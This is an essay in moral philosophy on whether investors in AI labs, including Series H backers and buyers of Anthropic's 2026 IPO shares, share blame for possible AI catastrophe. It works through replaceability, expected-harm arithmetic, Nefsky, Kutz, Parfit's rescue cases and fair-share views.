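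An investor falls outside Nefsky's test only if other money was guaranteed to replace hers. The test requires only that failure be possible, and a market crash in mid-May could have emptied the waiting list. Read strictly, the test therefore counts nearly every Series H investor as someone who could help. Nefsky avoids making too much of remote possibilities by letting the strength of the reason vary. It depends on how bad or good the outcome is, how large the contribution is, and probably how uncertain the outcome still is. The third factor was very weak for this round.

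Asker objects that this brings back a problem Nefsky criticises in the expected-difference reply. Both views offer only very weak reasons when success or failure is nearly settled. A defender of the helping view could say that the possibility of helping is always a strong reason, but Asker answers that a defender of expected differences could then say the same of any chance of making a difference, however small. I don't see how the helping view's reasons can be both strong and sensitive to the odds in a case like Series H.

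Waiting investors also differ from pumps because they would be doing the same kind of thing as the people they replace. In a note, Asker considers an outcome that is nearly certain because enough people will probably contribute. She suggests that someone who contributes before the outcome is settled is likely to help, and may even have a stronger reason to contribute. By that standard, a lead who committed in early May probably helped the round go ahead, while a fund that joined in the last days, after the money was already there, did not. Yet both bought into the same round, and it is odd that the fund could escape responsibility simply by waiting.

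Fanciullo objects to the test for a different reason. In his case One Mechanism, a single machine will release either 9,999 pints of water into the cart or none. One person can add a pint. Her pint is useless alone and unnoticeable among the others, so adding it seems pointless, although the suffering could continue for lack of water. Nefsky could reply that a machine does not act, so the suffering would not continue for lack of acts. But Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to add a pint as a person would be. He sees no good reason why her pint should help only if the other contributors are people.

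His argument has some force for funding rounds, where one fund may follow a fixed formula and another may deliberate for weeks. It would be strange if an investor's responsibility depended on which kind of fund she had joined. Still, the objection shows at most that Nefsky has drawn the line in the wrong place, not that only making a difference matters.

Nefsky does not think that passing her test clears someone of blame. She separates the question of why people should avoid acts that together could cause an avoidable harm from the question of why anyone should avoid being a cause of an inevitable one. Her example of the second is Bernard Williams's chemist George, who faces the same choice as Glover's weapons scientist. She says her approach need not answer the second question, though she shares the intuition that someone has a reason not to add imperceptibly to a victim's pain when the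 full harm is already inevitable. The fully replaceable investor is in George's position, so Nefsky leaves room to blame the investor but does not explain why the investor would be to blame.

*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, offers one possible account, arguing that people have a reason not to make a harm more secure. An extra investor can make a harm more secure even in an oversubscribed round, because one more of the other investors could then drop out without preventing the harm.

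### From a reason to a duty

An investor may have no duty to refuse even if refusing could help. Hindriks holds that a person is obliged to contribute to a good outcome only if she has a good enough prospect of helping and can raise the probability of that outcome to an appropriate extent. If the same standard applies to refusing, the Series H investor does not meet it, because her refusal hardly lowers the probability that the round goes ahead.

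Nefsky thinks the duty is usually imperfect, meaning that people satisfy it by refraining often enough over time. She develops the point in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* by comparing two drivers. Ms. Lavish drives a large SUV for fun nearly every Sunday, while Ms. Green hardly ever drives, apart from an occasional trip to the woods to hike. One trip by each may produce the same emissions. If the drivers also enjoy their trips equally, then judged by expected harm, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds it implausible that Green acts wrongly and equally implausible that Lavish does not.

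A fund that joins every large AI round resembles Lavish, and one that has invested once resembles Green. But the comparison is strained when a single decision involves $2 billion. The standard of "enough of the time" is sensible for Sunday drives but much less so for someone who gets perhaps three such chances in a lifetime.

Walsh (2023), in *Collective Impact*, goes further and denies that even a non-superfluous contribution creates an individual duty. He assigns the duty to collectives, such as governments, and to those who profit from the harm. That may excuse a shopper, but it does little to excuse investors, who invest to profit.

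### Taking part on purpose

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what they intentionally take part in. As Nefsky summarises his view, someone participates in a collective action if she acts with a "participatory intention", an intention to do her part in a joint project. She then shares authorship of the result and can say "We did it", even if her own act made no difference. On this view, it doesn't matter how many other investors were waiting.

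Kutz's view fits a funding round better than it fits many of the standard examples. The Series H investors bought into a common round to finance one company, whereas millions of drivers do not intend to do anything together. Several of the investors' partners praised the company in its announcement, and the head of Greenoaks said his firm was honoured to deepen the partnership. A payment of $2 billion is very good evidence of an intention to finance the lab, and much better evidence than a press release. On this view, only the investors who got in are participants, not those who merely waited.

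But the investors' part in the project depends on how we describe it. They intend to fund a successful business, and no sane investor intends a catastrophe. To hold them accountable for one, Kutz's defender must add that participants answer for their project's foreseeable risks as well as its purpose. That seems reasonable when the risk is part of the business they are funding. It also means that good intentions are not a complete defence for an investor who warned about the danger beforehand.

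Nefsky raises two objections to this kind of view. Suppose someone wonders why she should add her pint to the cart if it will not help, and we tell her that she would be doing her part. First, she can answer that a useless act is no part of relieving anyone's thirst, so we seem to be assuming the usefulness that she doubts. Second, if we say instead that she does her part by expressing solidarity, she might express it just as well by holding up a banner and keeping her water. On that view, a person who praised Anthropic loudly and invested nothing would participate as fully as Sequoia did.

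Both objections are strong when we want a reason to contribute to something good, but weaker when we are judging someone who has already paid. The investor cannot easily say that her $2 billion was no part of the financing, since the lab took it and gave her shares in return. Whether the project needed her is a different question. Nefsky notes that Kutz's view contains more than she presents, and she accepts that participation can have a role in a full account of morality, as long as something else explains why individual acts matter.

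Another version of the participation view does not require an intention. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren count a person as a participant if she adds to the quantity that causes the outcome and enough others add to it too. For investors that quantity would be money, so someone who hardly thought about what she was funding would still count. Nefsky shows that their proposal includes too many people. In her example, two villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man, and a rescuer who slips into the water raises its level imperceptibly. The rescuer would count as a participant in the drowning. Kutz's requirement of an intention avoids this result.

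In a revised version, Wieland argues that the reason to stay out grows stronger as it becomes more certain that the group will cause the harm. An investor would then have the strongest reason to stay out of a round that could not fail. Nefsky considers this a serious fault in an account of how people can prevent avoidable harm, and she is right, because effort should go where the outcome is still open. The view is more plausible as an account of why someone should stay out of something that will happen anyway.

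Neither version gives a way to measure how much an investor is responsible for. If adding to the total makes someone a participant, then a drop of water is enough, as a pint would be, and $2 million is enough, as $2 billion would be. Nefsky compares this to attending a symphony, where a person who stretches out over two seats does not participate twice as much. Someone can therefore accept that every Series H investor took part and still deny that an investor who supplied 3% of the money is responsible for 3% of the harm.

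## A few shares in Anthropic's 2026 public offering: when the stake is tiny

Since November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy a small part of Anthropic. The company priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share on 18 November, and the shares began trading on a stock exchange the next day. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

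The final total was higher because the banks running the sale used an option to buy another 147 million shares. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering came to about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and the other $2 billion or so went to its seven founders, who sold some of their own shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. This brought the total to $119.5 billion, of which Anthropic got about 98% before fees.

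### Who gets the buyer's money

Someone who bought $10,000 of shares in the offering got 120 of them, and on average about $9,800 of her money went to Anthropic.

Someone who bought on the stock exchange paid another shareholder, not Anthropic. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. An investor who paid $83 in the offering and sold at the opening price made $28.50 a share, all of it from the buyer. But people buy in an offering partly because they hope to sell to such buyers.

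An index fund holds all the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* says investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100 index quickly. Funds that follow the index would then have to buy its shares, mostly from other holders, whatever their savers think of AI. If Anthropic made up, say, 3% of such a fund, a saver with $10,000 in it would own $300 of Anthropic. Anthropic was not yet in the larger S&P 500 index, but savers in an S&P 500 fund already owned a little of it through Google and Amazon.

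### A ten-millionth of the money

In a 2026 forum dispute, one participant counted a billionth of the year's investment in AI as contributing a billionth of the expected harm. A critic answered that a lab which gets money from one investor raises less from others, so its funding rises slightly, but by less than the investor put in. The critic added that the lab may also borrow a little more cheaply and spend less effort on fundraising, and concluded that the effect on the risk is smaller than a billionth and not proportional to the sum invested.

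The participant who favoured the proportional count replied that one investment can attract more. If one person invests a dollar, another may follow with a second dollar, which can serve as collateral for borrowing two more. This seems plausible for a famous lead investor, but much less so for a $10,000 order that no other investor sees. The participant accepted that most people's share trading has minimal direct effect on companies, but made an exception for people who buy in an IPO.

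The expected toll of a purchase is

E = (c / M) × (1 − r) × Δp × N

where c is the buyer's stake, M the money raised, r the replacement rate, Δp the amount by which the offering raises the probability of a catastrophe, and N the number of people it would kill. Suppose that the offering raised $100 billion and added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The round effect is then 8 million expected deaths. A stake of $10,000 is one ten-millionth of the money, so its proportional toll is 0.8 deaths. If other buyers would have replaced 99% of it, the toll is 0.008 deaths.

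The table starts from that last figure and changes one input at a time. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the calculations are not from a published source.

| Change | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 0.008 |
| Nobody would have replaced the money | 0.8 |
| Others would have replaced 99.9% | 0.0008 |
| Others would have replaced all of it | 0 |
| Each dollar attracts three more | 3.2 |
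| The offering adds 1 percentage point | 0.08 |
| The offering adds 0.001 points | 0.00008 |
| The offering lowers the risk by 0.1 points | −0.008 |
| She buys a single share | 0.00007 |

A buyer would probably call both 99% and 99.9% "practically certain", but the toll is ten times smaller at 99.9%. The 0.1 points are the most doubtful input, because Anthropic could have borrowed money or sold more shares privately instead.

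Even 0.008 deaths is not obviously negligible. By Aylsworth and Pham's figure for American drivers, it equals the expected deaths from about 67 years of driving.

The critic's two conclusions are separate. If other investors would replace 99% of any stake, the effect is a hundred times smaller but still proportional to the stake. A curved relation between money and risk doesn't change this much for a sum as small as $10,000, because a very short piece of a curve is almost straight. But the size of the effect does depend on where her money falls on the curve. If risk grew with the square root of the money, the last dollar would add half as much as the average dollar, and 0.008 would become 0.004.

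In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye follows the philosopher Avram Hiller and estimates the harm from one person's greenhouse gases by multiplying the total expected harm by that person's share of emissions. He reasons that the chance of causing harm grows with the size of the emission, and that we know of nothing else that affects it. By this method, a 40-kilometre Sunday drive takes about five hours off someone's life. But a buyer of Anthropic's shares knows that other investors wanted them, since Hindustan Times reports that orders came to nearly seven times the shares available. She has to adjust the proportional figure for the investors whose orders weren't filled.

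Her order can still make a difference despite those people, because orders influence the price and size of an offering. Anthropic planned to sell 801.4 million shares at $70 to $78 but sold 956.4 million at $83, even before the banks used their option. Suppose orders came to about $450 billion and the banks raised the price by $1 for every $45 billion of orders. An order of $10,000 then has a 1 in 4.5 million chance of triggering a $1 rise, which would bring Anthropic another $1.1 billion. On average, the order adds about $245 to what Anthropic raises, so the replacement rate is 97.5%. If the banks ignore small orders when they set the price, the rate is closer to 100%.

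### Companies that are not short of money

Since 2023, people on these forums have quoted the rule that investors should avoid an AI company only if it might be short of funds. The rule permits investing in Google and Microsoft, because they seem to have all the cash they can use.

Critics of the rule replied in 2026 that even the richest technology companies were now borrowing to build data centres, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars that year. If these companies need loans to build as much as they want, a higher share price may help them build more by making lenders more willing to lend.

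A commenter in *Ethical AI investments?* estimated this effect for Microsoft, in a thread that seems to date from about 2023. He supposed that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares would lower the share price by one cent for a month. He also guessed that a fall in the share price from $300 to $100 would raise the company's interest rate from 2% to 4%. On debts of $60 billion, a one-cent fall would then add $60,000 a year in interest, or $5,000 for the month. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending went on AI, the sale would cut AI spending by $500, or about 0.17% of the value of the shares sold.

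The commenter admitted that the margin of error was larger than the estimate. But his model shows what borrowing changes. If the debt were five times as large and half of the spending went on AI, the same sale would cut AI spending by $12,500, or about 4% of the money. (These new inputs are also invented.)

Some investors think a small purchase has no lasting effect on the share price, because large funds decide what a share is worth and trade until the price returns to that level. In that case, the buyer's money only goes to whoever sells to her. Others answer that even a tiny purchase raises the price a little on average. Neither side offered evidence that settles the question.

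The rule produces an odd result for Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, the company had committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. The offering easily covers the first sum but only about a quarter of the second. Business Today also reports a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 and attributes it to data-centre costs. That is hard to reconcile with the adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion that WKNO reports for the same period, so most of the loss was probably not cash.

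Anthropic needed money to meet such commitments, but it had far more buyers than shares, so it did not need any particular small buyer. Under the rule, people should still avoid its shares, because the rule depends on whether a company needs money, which is only a rough guide to the replacement rate. The rule works better for a lab that cannot fill its round, such as OpenAI that autumn.

### Effects that nobody can notice

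A small investor may reject this arithmetic and say that an effect too small for anyone to notice cannot make an act wrong. Parfit lists this belief as the fifth mistake in moral mathematics.

He argues against it with a case called the Harmless Torturers. A thousand victims are each wired to an instrument, and each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly raises the current on every instrument. The victims end up in agony, but no single press makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. An article in the New Statesman compares these torturers with a thousand who each torture one victim. The result is the same, and the Harmless Torturers seem to have behaved just as badly.

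Kagan denies that such a case is possible. If someone asked a victim after every increase whether he was in pain, he would say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must change at some step, so he must be able to feel at least one of the increases. A torturer who does not know which increase that is has a chance of causing it, so the threshold argument applies.

Nefsky replied in 2011 that a victim's answer about how he feels can change even if the feeling has not. As Nye presents her reply, a victim may start to report pain at the 21st step although that step feels no worse than the 20th. He realises somewhere between the 15th and the 25th step that he feels worse than at the start, and exactly when he says so is partly chance. There may also be no fact about which step makes his pain worse, just as there may be no single grain that turns a few grains of sand into a heap. In *Making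 a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, agrees with Nefsky that the steps can all be imperceptible. Each shade in a row of paint samples can look identical to the next, although the first and last are plainly different. In the same way, each small step can feel the same to the victim as the one before, even though many steps together make a difference that the victim feels.

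Spiekermann concludes that a torturer should ask whether her press belongs to a group of presses just large enough for the victim to feel, rather than consider it with everyone else's held fixed. If there is some chance that all the others in the group will press and some chance that none will, she and they together add to the expected harm. But if the other 999 have already pressed, there is no longer any chance that none of the others in such a group will, so Spiekermann would permit the last press, which Parfit was inclined to forbid.

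Under Spiekermann's proposal, a buyer of Anthropic's shares has to ask how many orders would have to disappear before the company noticed. Orders were nearly seven times the shares on sale, so about six-sevenths of them would have had to disappear before any shares were left unsold. That could have happened in a crash, so the buyer did contribute to expected harm with others. But the proposal requires only some positive probability and gives no way to turn it into an amount, so it can't distinguish well between her and someone who buys into a round that is struggling to fill.

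Nye does give an amount. He accepts that there may be no fact about which presses hurt, but looks at every reasonable way of drawing the line. Suppose, to shrink his example, that four torturers together cause 100 units of pain. Each column after the first is one way of dividing the pain among the steps:

| Step | Spread evenly | All at one step | At two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
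| 2 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A torturer who is equally likely to be responsible for any of the four steps causes 25 units of expected pain in every column. It doesn't matter which column is right, or whether any of them is. In the full case, each torturer causes a thousandth of the agony of each of a thousand victims, which is as bad as torturing one person single-handedly.

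The weak point is the assumption that the chances are equal. If she knows that the other three will press, she is responsible for the fourth step, and the columns give 25, 0 and 50. Nye's method then no longer gives a single answer, which is as much a problem for it as a known queue of buyers is for Kagan's argument about the butcher.

The puzzle about perception matters less for the kind of catastrophe in the table, because even though nobody can feel a slightly higher chance of dying, there is a definite fact about whether 8 billion people die. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's approach does. Nefsky's objection is stronger for effects such as a lab becoming slightly less careful, where there may be no fact about which dollar made the difference.

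### Too weak or too strong

Nefsky also argues that, even when the chances are clear, anyone who takes the expected-harm approach to climate change must either excuse nearly everyone or condemn people who seem to do nothing wrong.

The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway may cover nearly everyone because of timing. Budolfson points out that if one drive pushes emissions past some threshold, other people's driving would have done so a tiny fraction of a second later. Broome answers that the weather is chaotic, so even such a delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky replies that the delay is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so these chances cancel out. She allows one very unlikely exception, in which global emissions peak exactly at a threshold and one more drive decides whether they ever cross it.

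The same reasoning applies to a lab's budget. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $10,000 from customers about every ten seconds. If it were $10,000 short when it wanted to order a data centre, it would have the money ten seconds later. The delay would matter only if something stopped the lab during those seconds, such as a government order to halt all training.

If the chance is still large enough to make Ms. Lavish's weekly drives wrong, Ms. Green's rare trip is wrong too. Investing has a similar problem, because expected harm and expected profit both grow with the stake. If it is wrong to put $10 million into AI shares every year, it is also wrong to buy one share once. Nefsky adds that complicity views have the same problem if they treat each act of taking part as wrong unless something outweighs it.

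The objection is weaker for shares than for drives. Green has to give up a hike, but a person who avoids Anthropic can put her $83 into another company and expect a similar return, so she gives up very little by following a rule against buying even one share. Avoiding index funds is harder because she may have to pay higher fees or hold fewer kinds of company. Nefsky's idea of refraining often enough seems to fit that case better.

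*When is inefficacy objectionable* tests whether any benefit a torturer gets from pressing the button outweighs the pain she adds. By this test, the verdict is the same for one torturer as for all.

This link can fail when other investors would have replaced the buyer. Suppose a buyer values preventing a death at $10 million, the offering adds only 0.001 percentage points of risk, and the benefit is the first-day gain of 17%. All the buyers together gained about $16 billion and caused 80,000 expected deaths, a loss of $800 billion. But if others would have replaced 99% of one buyer's money, that buyer gained $1,700 and caused a loss of $800. The purchase therefore passes the test for each buyer separately but fails it badly for all of them together. Acting together would remove the conflict only if the people waiting to buy in their place also agreed to stay out.

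### One chance in a trillion

In the main example, a $10,000 stake with 99% replacement raises the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. Some people think a sensible person should treat such a probability as zero. Nobody can estimate it reliably, and a person who took every chance of that size seriously would never finish deliberating.

The usual reason for ignoring tiny probabilities is that very large stakes can otherwise overwhelm everything else. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected toll of buying $10,000 of shares is 0.008 deaths, which is too small to do that. But if the buyer also counts a quadrillion people who might live in the future, the expected toll becomes 1,000 deaths, and many people would sooner doubt the method than accept that result.

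However, if everyone ignores tiny probabilities, nobody counts the harm they do together. Ten million buyers with $10,000 each could supply the whole $100 billion. If nobody would replace them, each would add one in 10 billion to the risk, and together they would add the full 0.1 percentage points. Yet each could ignore their own contribution if the cut-off were one in a billion.

The proposal also fails to distinguish a small probability from a small change in probability. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and the purchase raises it to 5.0000000001%. A rule that discards improbable outcomes would not discard this one, because nobody would ignore a 5% chance of disaster. The rule would excuse the buyer only if it discarded small differences between probabilities, but then it would also let a group raise the risk from 5% to 100% in steps that each seemed too small to count.

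A better reason to set the figure aside is that the decision may have other, larger effects. One participant in the 2026 dispute defended buying an index fund by arguing that higher savings would leave more time for AI safety research and for calling members of Congress.

### Investing and giving the gains away

Some people would go further, investing in AI companies on purpose and donating the profits to make AI safer. One commenter, who works at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the effects of investing and donating in dollars. He assumed that a pause in AI development would cut spending on data centres by $1 trillion. He gave METR a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause, and credited it with a tenth of the cut if it did. METR's work would then prevent $2.5 billion of spending on average. If another $50 million could double this effect, each dollar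 donated would prevent $50 of spending.

By this estimate, someone who adds $100 to Anthropic's budget can offset the effect by donating $2. A buyer who put $10,000 into the offering added about $100 if other investors would have supplied the other 99%. If no one else would have supplied any of it, she would need to donate only $200, and her shares had gained $1,700 by the end of the first day.

Another commenter objected that this calculation depends mostly on guesses about METR, and that companies can also spend money in ways that multiply its effect. Lobbying against a pause might bring $20 of extra building for each dollar. If Anthropic spent the whole extra $100 on this lobbying, the buyer would have to donate $40 instead of $2, which she could still easily afford. The argument fails only if the estimate of 50 to 1 is far too high, and nobody has tested that estimate.

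The profits are also less certain than they look. Only the return above what she could have earned elsewhere counts, and past returns are a poor guide to that. Someone who bought Anthropic at the opening price on its first day was down 13% by the close. A more careful version of the argument treats the shares as a hedge, since they will be worth most if AI companies succeed. Money for safety work may be most needed then, although it could also come too late to help.

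A commenter on *Ethical AI investments?* thought selling the shares would have almost no effect, but still felt it was wrong to choose to profit from acts that might destroy humanity. A donation does not resolve that objection, because the donor still took the profit. It also does not remove the bias that Dai feared would come from owning part of a lab.

The donor also has to discount both her share purchase and her donation for the chance that someone else would have supplied the money. If other people would have bought her shares, other donors might have given METR its $50 million. If she counts her purchase at 1% of its face value and her donation at 100%, she needs evidence that money is much harder for charities to replace than for Anthropic.

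## Parfit's trapped miners: whether a joint result can be divided into shares

An investor who supplies $2 billion of a $10 billion round has a pro-rata share of 20%. That figure might measure how much of the result she produced. It might also be a fair way to divide a burden, such as the cost of repairing the damage. Parfit uses the case of the trapped miners to argue against shares as a measure of what someone produced, and the case helps the investor who says that others would have supplied the money.

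### The fifth rescuer

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft as floodwater rises. Four people standing on a platform would be just heavy enough to raise a lift and save them all. Parfit can be one of the four, or he can go elsewhere and save ten other people on his own. If he goes, a fifth person will take his place on the platform, and he knows all this.

On what Parfit calls the Share-of-the-Total View, each rescuer produces an equal part of the joint benefit. A rescuer's share is 25 lives if four people go to the platform and 20 if all five do. Both figures are higher than the ten lives he could save elsewhere, so the view implies that he should go to the platform. This is the wrong choice if the other four are going, because they would save the miners without him. If he goes elsewhere, the five rescuers save 110 people instead of 100.

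The fifth rescuer is like an investor waiting to get into a full funding round. Suppose four investors can finance a project that will kill a hundred people, and a fifth will replace any of them who drops out. If joining the rescue does not save 25 miners, then joining the investors does not kill 25 people. So the case favours the replaceability claim about what one person's act changes. A critic who blames the investor for a quarter of the deaths must either give the unneeded rescuer credit for saving a quarter of the miners or explain why being replaceable removes credit but not blame.

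This support depends on how likely it is that someone would replace the rescuer. If there is a chance q that nobody takes his place, joining saves 100q lives on average, so he should go elsewhere only if q is below 10%. (This extension of the case is not from a published source.) The chance that nobody would have replaced Tallinn in Anthropic's first round might have been 5%, in which case the rescuer should leave, or 20%, in which case he should stay.

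Parfit applies the same reasoning to a choice between saving J's life and saving K's arm. If he does not save J, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm, so he should save the arm. He admits that this departs from the ordinary use of "benefit", since most people would say that whoever saves J's life benefits J. Cullity (2000) keeps the ordinary use in *Pooled Beneficence*. He thinks that a person who joins a rescue party benefits the people it saves, even if someone else would otherwise have taken that person's place. The two philosophers agree about what would have happened. Similarly, an investor can truthfully say both "I helped to finance this lab" and "my money changed nothing".

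### Correcting the shares

Parfit tries to keep the idea of a share by correcting it. If he joins the other four people on the platform, each of their shares falls from 25 lives to 20. He subtracts their combined loss from his own share and gets 20 − (4 × 5) = 0, which is the right answer.

The correction fails in Parfit's Second Rescue Mission. Four people are again needed to save the hundred miners, but nobody is standing by to replace them, and one of the four could save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the miners is 25, so by that count he would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners would die. To avoid this, he must also count what he adds to the others' shares. The other three save 25 each only if he joins them, so his total is 25 + 75 = 100. But the same is true of each of the four, so their totals add up to 400. Parfit concludes that this is no longer a share view.

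A little algebra shows that the same thing happens with any way of dividing the total. Let V be the joint result if he joins, V₀ the result if he does not, and s his share. The shares of the others add up to V − s if he joins and to V₀ if he does not. His corrected total is therefore

s + (V − s) − V₀ = V − V₀

The share s cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the group divides the result equally, by weight on the platform or by money invested. Once an investor's share includes her whole effect on the others' shares, it equals the difference she makes to the joint result.

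### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

Parfit thought people can act wrongly even when their individual acts make no difference. If two gunmen each fire a fatal shot, neither makes the victim's fate any worse, but Parfit thought both act wrongly because together they kill the victim. He defined the group responsible for a harm as the smallest group of whom it is true that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. The group has to be the smallest because the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire is plainly not one of the killers.

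This test gives strange results for a funding round. In an invented example, ten investors put in $3 billion each, the lab needs all $30 billion, and other people are waiting with another $12 billion. The waiting money could replace any four of the ten but not five, so any five could have stopped the round by withdrawing together. There are 252 such groups, all tied as the smallest that could have stopped it, and each investor belongs to half of them. Parfit meets the same difficulty in his Third Rescue Mission, where five people stand on the platform although four are enough. Any two could have prevented the rescue by staying away, and he admits that there is no single smallest group.

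If the people waiting to invest have $30 billion, all ten investors could drop out and the round would still go ahead. The test can then include the ten in the group that causes the harm only by also including people who invested nothing.

For benefits, Parfit adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that she believes is already too large. If a water cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow. An investor who claimed the reverse for harms, that nobody has a reason to stay out of a group already large enough to do the damage, would have to accept that a gunman who knew the other gunman would fire had no reason to hold his own fire. Parfit appealed to groups to avoid that conclusion. Cullity reports Michael Otsuka's related objection that if nobody's withdrawal would reduce the benefit, every contributor should believe that the group is too large, so none of them has a reason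 to contribute.

Four years after the book appeared, Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups altogether in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). "The mistake was mine", he wrote, because we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. He distinguishes what would be right if a person knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what she has reason to believe. His example is another group of trapped miners. Ten men are in one of two shafts, with equal probability. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Given what she has reason to believe, closing the third is right because it saves nine lives instead of an average of five, even though one of the other gates would save all ten.

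Parfit thinks that people should choose, and that we should blame them, according to what they had reason to believe. He also says that only individuals can deserve blame. A group may do worse than it could have even if each member did the best she could given what the others did, but it does not follow that the group deserves blame. Baum's *Doing Wrong with Others* (2025) asks a related question, whether people who always do what is right are guaranteed to achieve the best result they could reach together. It argues that consequentialists can say yes for a broad class of cases and must say no for another important class, but that this does not defeat their theory.

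If the 1988 draft is correct, an investor who has excellent reason to expect a replacement can no longer be condemned for belonging to a harmful set, only for the difference she can expect to make. In the case of the gunmen, a man who thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will miss adds a tenth of a death on average by firing. That is enough to make firing wrong, but it does not explain why he seems as guilty as a man who fires alone, so the book is more convincing than the draft on this case.

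The book's principle still does not explain why someone who makes no difference belongs to the harmful set. Nefsky raises this question in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, and notes that Parfit conceded in 1986 that his rules for membership left out the acts he wanted them to cover. The gunman cannot easily use her question to deny that he belongs to the set, since his bullet was fatal, and neither can an investor whose money paid for the lab's chips.

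### Dividing a cost and dividing blame

Suppose that the gunmen's victim leaves a widow who needs $1 million. It would be wrong for her to get nothing because each man can point to the other, or to collect the full sum twice. Paying $500,000 each seems fair. Accepting this split doesn't require believing that each man produced half a death, so the argument about the miners doesn't count against it.

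Blame, unlike a bill, has no fixed total that the shares must add up to. Each of the two gunmen is guilty of a whole killing, and a third would not reduce their guilt. So someone can hold that an investor with 20% of a round owes 20% of the cost of a disaster without believing that she caused 20% of it or is 20% as blameworthy as a sole investor would be. Some legal and accounting rules divide burdens this way.

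Dividing the cost into shares would serve no purpose after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or be compensated. A share of the cost could matter only before such a catastrophe, for instance if investors had to buy insurance or pay for safety research in proportion to their stakes. For smaller disasters, it could also matter afterwards.

### Pulling one's weight

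Duties can also be divided into shares, and philosophers usually mean these shares when they speak of fairness. Cullity begins with aid agencies, which pool donations and buy food in large quantities. He doubts that one donation can ever trigger another shipment, because the agency will cover any small shortfall by raising more funds or spending less on administration. He wants to show that people can still have a duty to donate.

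One of his arguments starts from the claim that if a person can only act alone to help someone or do nothing, it can be wrong to do nothing. Helping through a pool is better than helping alone, so if the pool is the only way to help, it is at least as wrong to do nothing. He knows that arguments of this form can fail. If one of a driver's three routes to the Town Hall closes, its traffic may move onto another, making the route that had been best too slow. His argument therefore requires that removing one option does not change how much better or worse the others are. Even then, it seems weak when another person would take a contributor's place, because the pool would help just as many people without her.

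The appeal to fairness avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the effect. On Nefsky's reading, Cullity thinks that a group can have a duty to bring about a good result or prevent a bad one. A member who stays out while others do the work treats them unfairly, and they can hold her to "pulling one's weight in what we all ought to be doing".

Cullity develops this idea of unfairness in other work on free riding. *Moral Free Riding* (1995) argues that it can be unfair not to pay for a good that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, even if one never chose to accept it. *Public goods and fairness* (2008) holds that when free riding is wrong, it is wrong because it is unfair.

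A lower risk of catastrophe is a good of this kind. Suppose that ten funds give up a profitable investment to keep money from a reckless lab, and that two outsiders invest in place of two of the funds. The outsiders benefit from any safety gained because the other eight places stay empty, and they also collect returns that the funds gave up. That seems clearly unfair, even if each outsider could say that someone else would have invested instead.

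But Cullity's charge applies only when other people are already doing their part, because until then, he says, nobody is taking advantage of anyone. Nefsky regards this as a gap, since it gives no one a reason to act first. It also limits how far the argument applies to the 2026 rounds. The press reported no refusals on principle, so a fund that joined was not exploiting any known sacrifice.

Liam Murphy's account of fair shares, published in 2000, does not have this gap. According to Hindriks, who quotes it, Murphy holds that a principle should demand the same of a person whether or not others comply. Suppose full compliance would require each of ten funds to give $100 million to safety research, and nine refuse. The tenth still owes $100 million, rather than the full $1 billion or nothing.

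This idea, applied to refusing to invest, is the fair-share view's most direct answer to the replaceability claim. If all investors ought to stay out of a lab, then each must stay out even if others won't. However, Murphy was writing about duties to help people, and his main aim was to protect those who comply from having to make up for those who don't. His limit on what can be demanded of people does not, without further argument, give anyone a reason to make a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

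Hindriks objects to views on which a person's duty does not depend on what others will do. In his case of three nurses, each has a different medicine, and the patient will survive only if she gets all three. If two of the nurses refuse, the third cannot save her by giving his. Hindriks's own standard is a good enough chance of helping, and a smaller chance is enough when the stakes are higher. After an hour without success, it is permissible to stop looking for a lost teddy bear, but not for a lost child, even if the chance of finding either is the same. Similarly, even a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe could be enough. But an investor's refusal has no chance of preventing one if another investor is certain to provide the money instead.

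### Whether a useless push can be a fair share

Glover had already attacked the argument from fairness. He imagines eight people who need to get a car up a hill, when six would be enough to push it. It is unfair for two of them to stand by, because the others then have to push harder. But nobody has to vote harder because someone else stayed at home, so he thinks the complaint against the non-voter is mere resentment. Nefsky replies that the unfairness lies in relying on others to do what everyone ought to do, whether or not this makes their task harder.

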